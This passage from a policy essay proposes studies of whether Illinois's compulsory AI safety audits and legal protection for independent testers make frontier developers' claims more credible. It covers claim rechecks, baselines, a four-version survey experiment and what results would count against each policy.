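Audits were compulsory throughout the study, and investors became more confident when a public body started checking the auditors. This matters for AI because the Illinois law gives nobody that job. Researchers also can't use the same method for frontier developers, because the study covered 4,289 companies with American auditors, while the Illinois law will cover only a handful.

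### Nobody has measured the effect of protecting testers

No published study appears to have measured whether legal protection for independent testers makes people believe audit claims more. Bug bounty records show how many faults outsiders report, and surveys of bug hunters measure how much they value protection, but neither covers the people who read audit reports. Protection could also lower public trust in auditing by exposing bad audits.

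### Checking audited claims one by one

Following individual claims would test Illinois's audits better than comparing companies, because there are so few developers that one bad year at one of them could decide the comparison. A university team could list every commitment in each developer's framework that is specific enough to check, and count each as passed unless the audit report mentioned a deviation. The team would record the model version, the dates and whether the auditor had tested the claim or taken the company's word. It would also count the commitments too vague to check, because a developer could avoid contradiction by promising nothing definite.

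The team would then check for two years whether incident reports, whistleblowers, independent testers or later auditors contradicted a claim that had passed an audit. A contradiction would count only if it concerned the same version and period as the claim. Suppose Corvane's auditor accepts that a filter worked in every supported language in March. Evidence that the March version failed in three languages would contradict the claim, but a failure in a version released in July would not. Two reviewers who did not know the auditor's name would decide doubtful cases.

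A claim may go uncontradicted because nobody examined it, so the team would also need to recheck a random sample, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did. Five developers that each made 40 checkable claims a year would produce 400 in two years. If the team rechecked 100 of them and found 10 false, it would estimate an error rate of 10%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The true margin would be wider, because false claims tend to cluster by developer.

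That rate means little without a comparison. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, so the team could list and recheck 100 claims from 2027, before the Illinois duty starts. Suppose 25 of those are false, compared with 10 of the 100 audited claims. Developers might have improved without audits, so the team should also follow claims that the audit leaves out, such as how promptly a developer reports incidents. If the error rate for those fell from 25% to 20% over the same period, the team could attribute 10 of the 15 points to the audits. Gipper and colleagues used the same method with far more companies.

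The team would have to start in 2027 to get that baseline. It should also record whether an auditor hired under the White House accord had checked each 2027 claim, which would let it compare voluntary and compulsory audits directly. The accord's signatories would have to agree to share the results.

The effect of protecting testers needs a separate comparison. Developers could open a random half of the passed claims to testers with full legal and account protection, either by agreement or because a law requires it. Suppose testers correctly contradict 16 of the 200 protected claims and 6 of the other 200. That gap would be just large enough to distinguish from chance if the claims were independent, but they are not, so the test would probably have to run for several more years. The team should recheck every reported contradiction, because otherwise careless accusations would make protection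 appear to work.

### Asking readers what they believe

A survey experiment could run alongside this and give an answer within months. Each participant would read about a fictional developer that had passed an audit, in one of four versions:

| | Testers protected | Testers not protected |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit required by law** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Audit chosen by the developer** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

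Researchers should ask survey participants, "Of 100 statements this auditor approved, how many do you think are true?" rather than how much they trust the developer. They could then compare the answers directly with the rechecks. If 90% of approved claims proved true on recheck, a guess of 60 would be too sceptical and a guess of 99 too trusting. Researchers should then ask what the audit covered and who chose the auditor, to find out whether participants had noticed.

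If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of about 30 points, as they did for high-stakes uses in Scharowski and colleagues' survey, about 1,130 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of either policy. Finding out whether protecting testers adds five points more under compulsory audits than under voluntary ones would take about 4,500 participants.

### What would count against each policy

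Compulsory audits would have failed as a way to make claims credible if rechecks found that claims that passed an audit were false about as often as similar unaudited claims. If the survey also showed that the legal requirement made people more confident, the law would be doing harm by raising trust in claims that were no more likely to be true. If the auditor had relied on the company's word for most of the false claims, lawmakers could keep the audit requirement and give auditors better access.

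Protection for testers would have failed if protected testers proved no more claims false than unprotected testers did, or if most of their accusations turned out to be wrong. A fall in public trust alone would not show that protection had failed, since people might have been too trusting before. But it would be harmful if readers also stopped believing claims that held up when rechecked.

If Congress passes the immunity in the FRONTIER Act, researchers could compare claims approved by immune IVOs with similar claims approved by compliance auditors, who would not be immune. A higher error rate among the IVOs would count against auditor immunity, but only if the comparison were limited to factual claims that both kinds of auditor had checked, because judging whether safeguards are adequate is harder.

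Whoever runs these tests should take no money from developers or auditors. Before the first Illinois reports arrive, they should also publish how large a difference would change their minds, so that no one can move the threshold after seeing the results.
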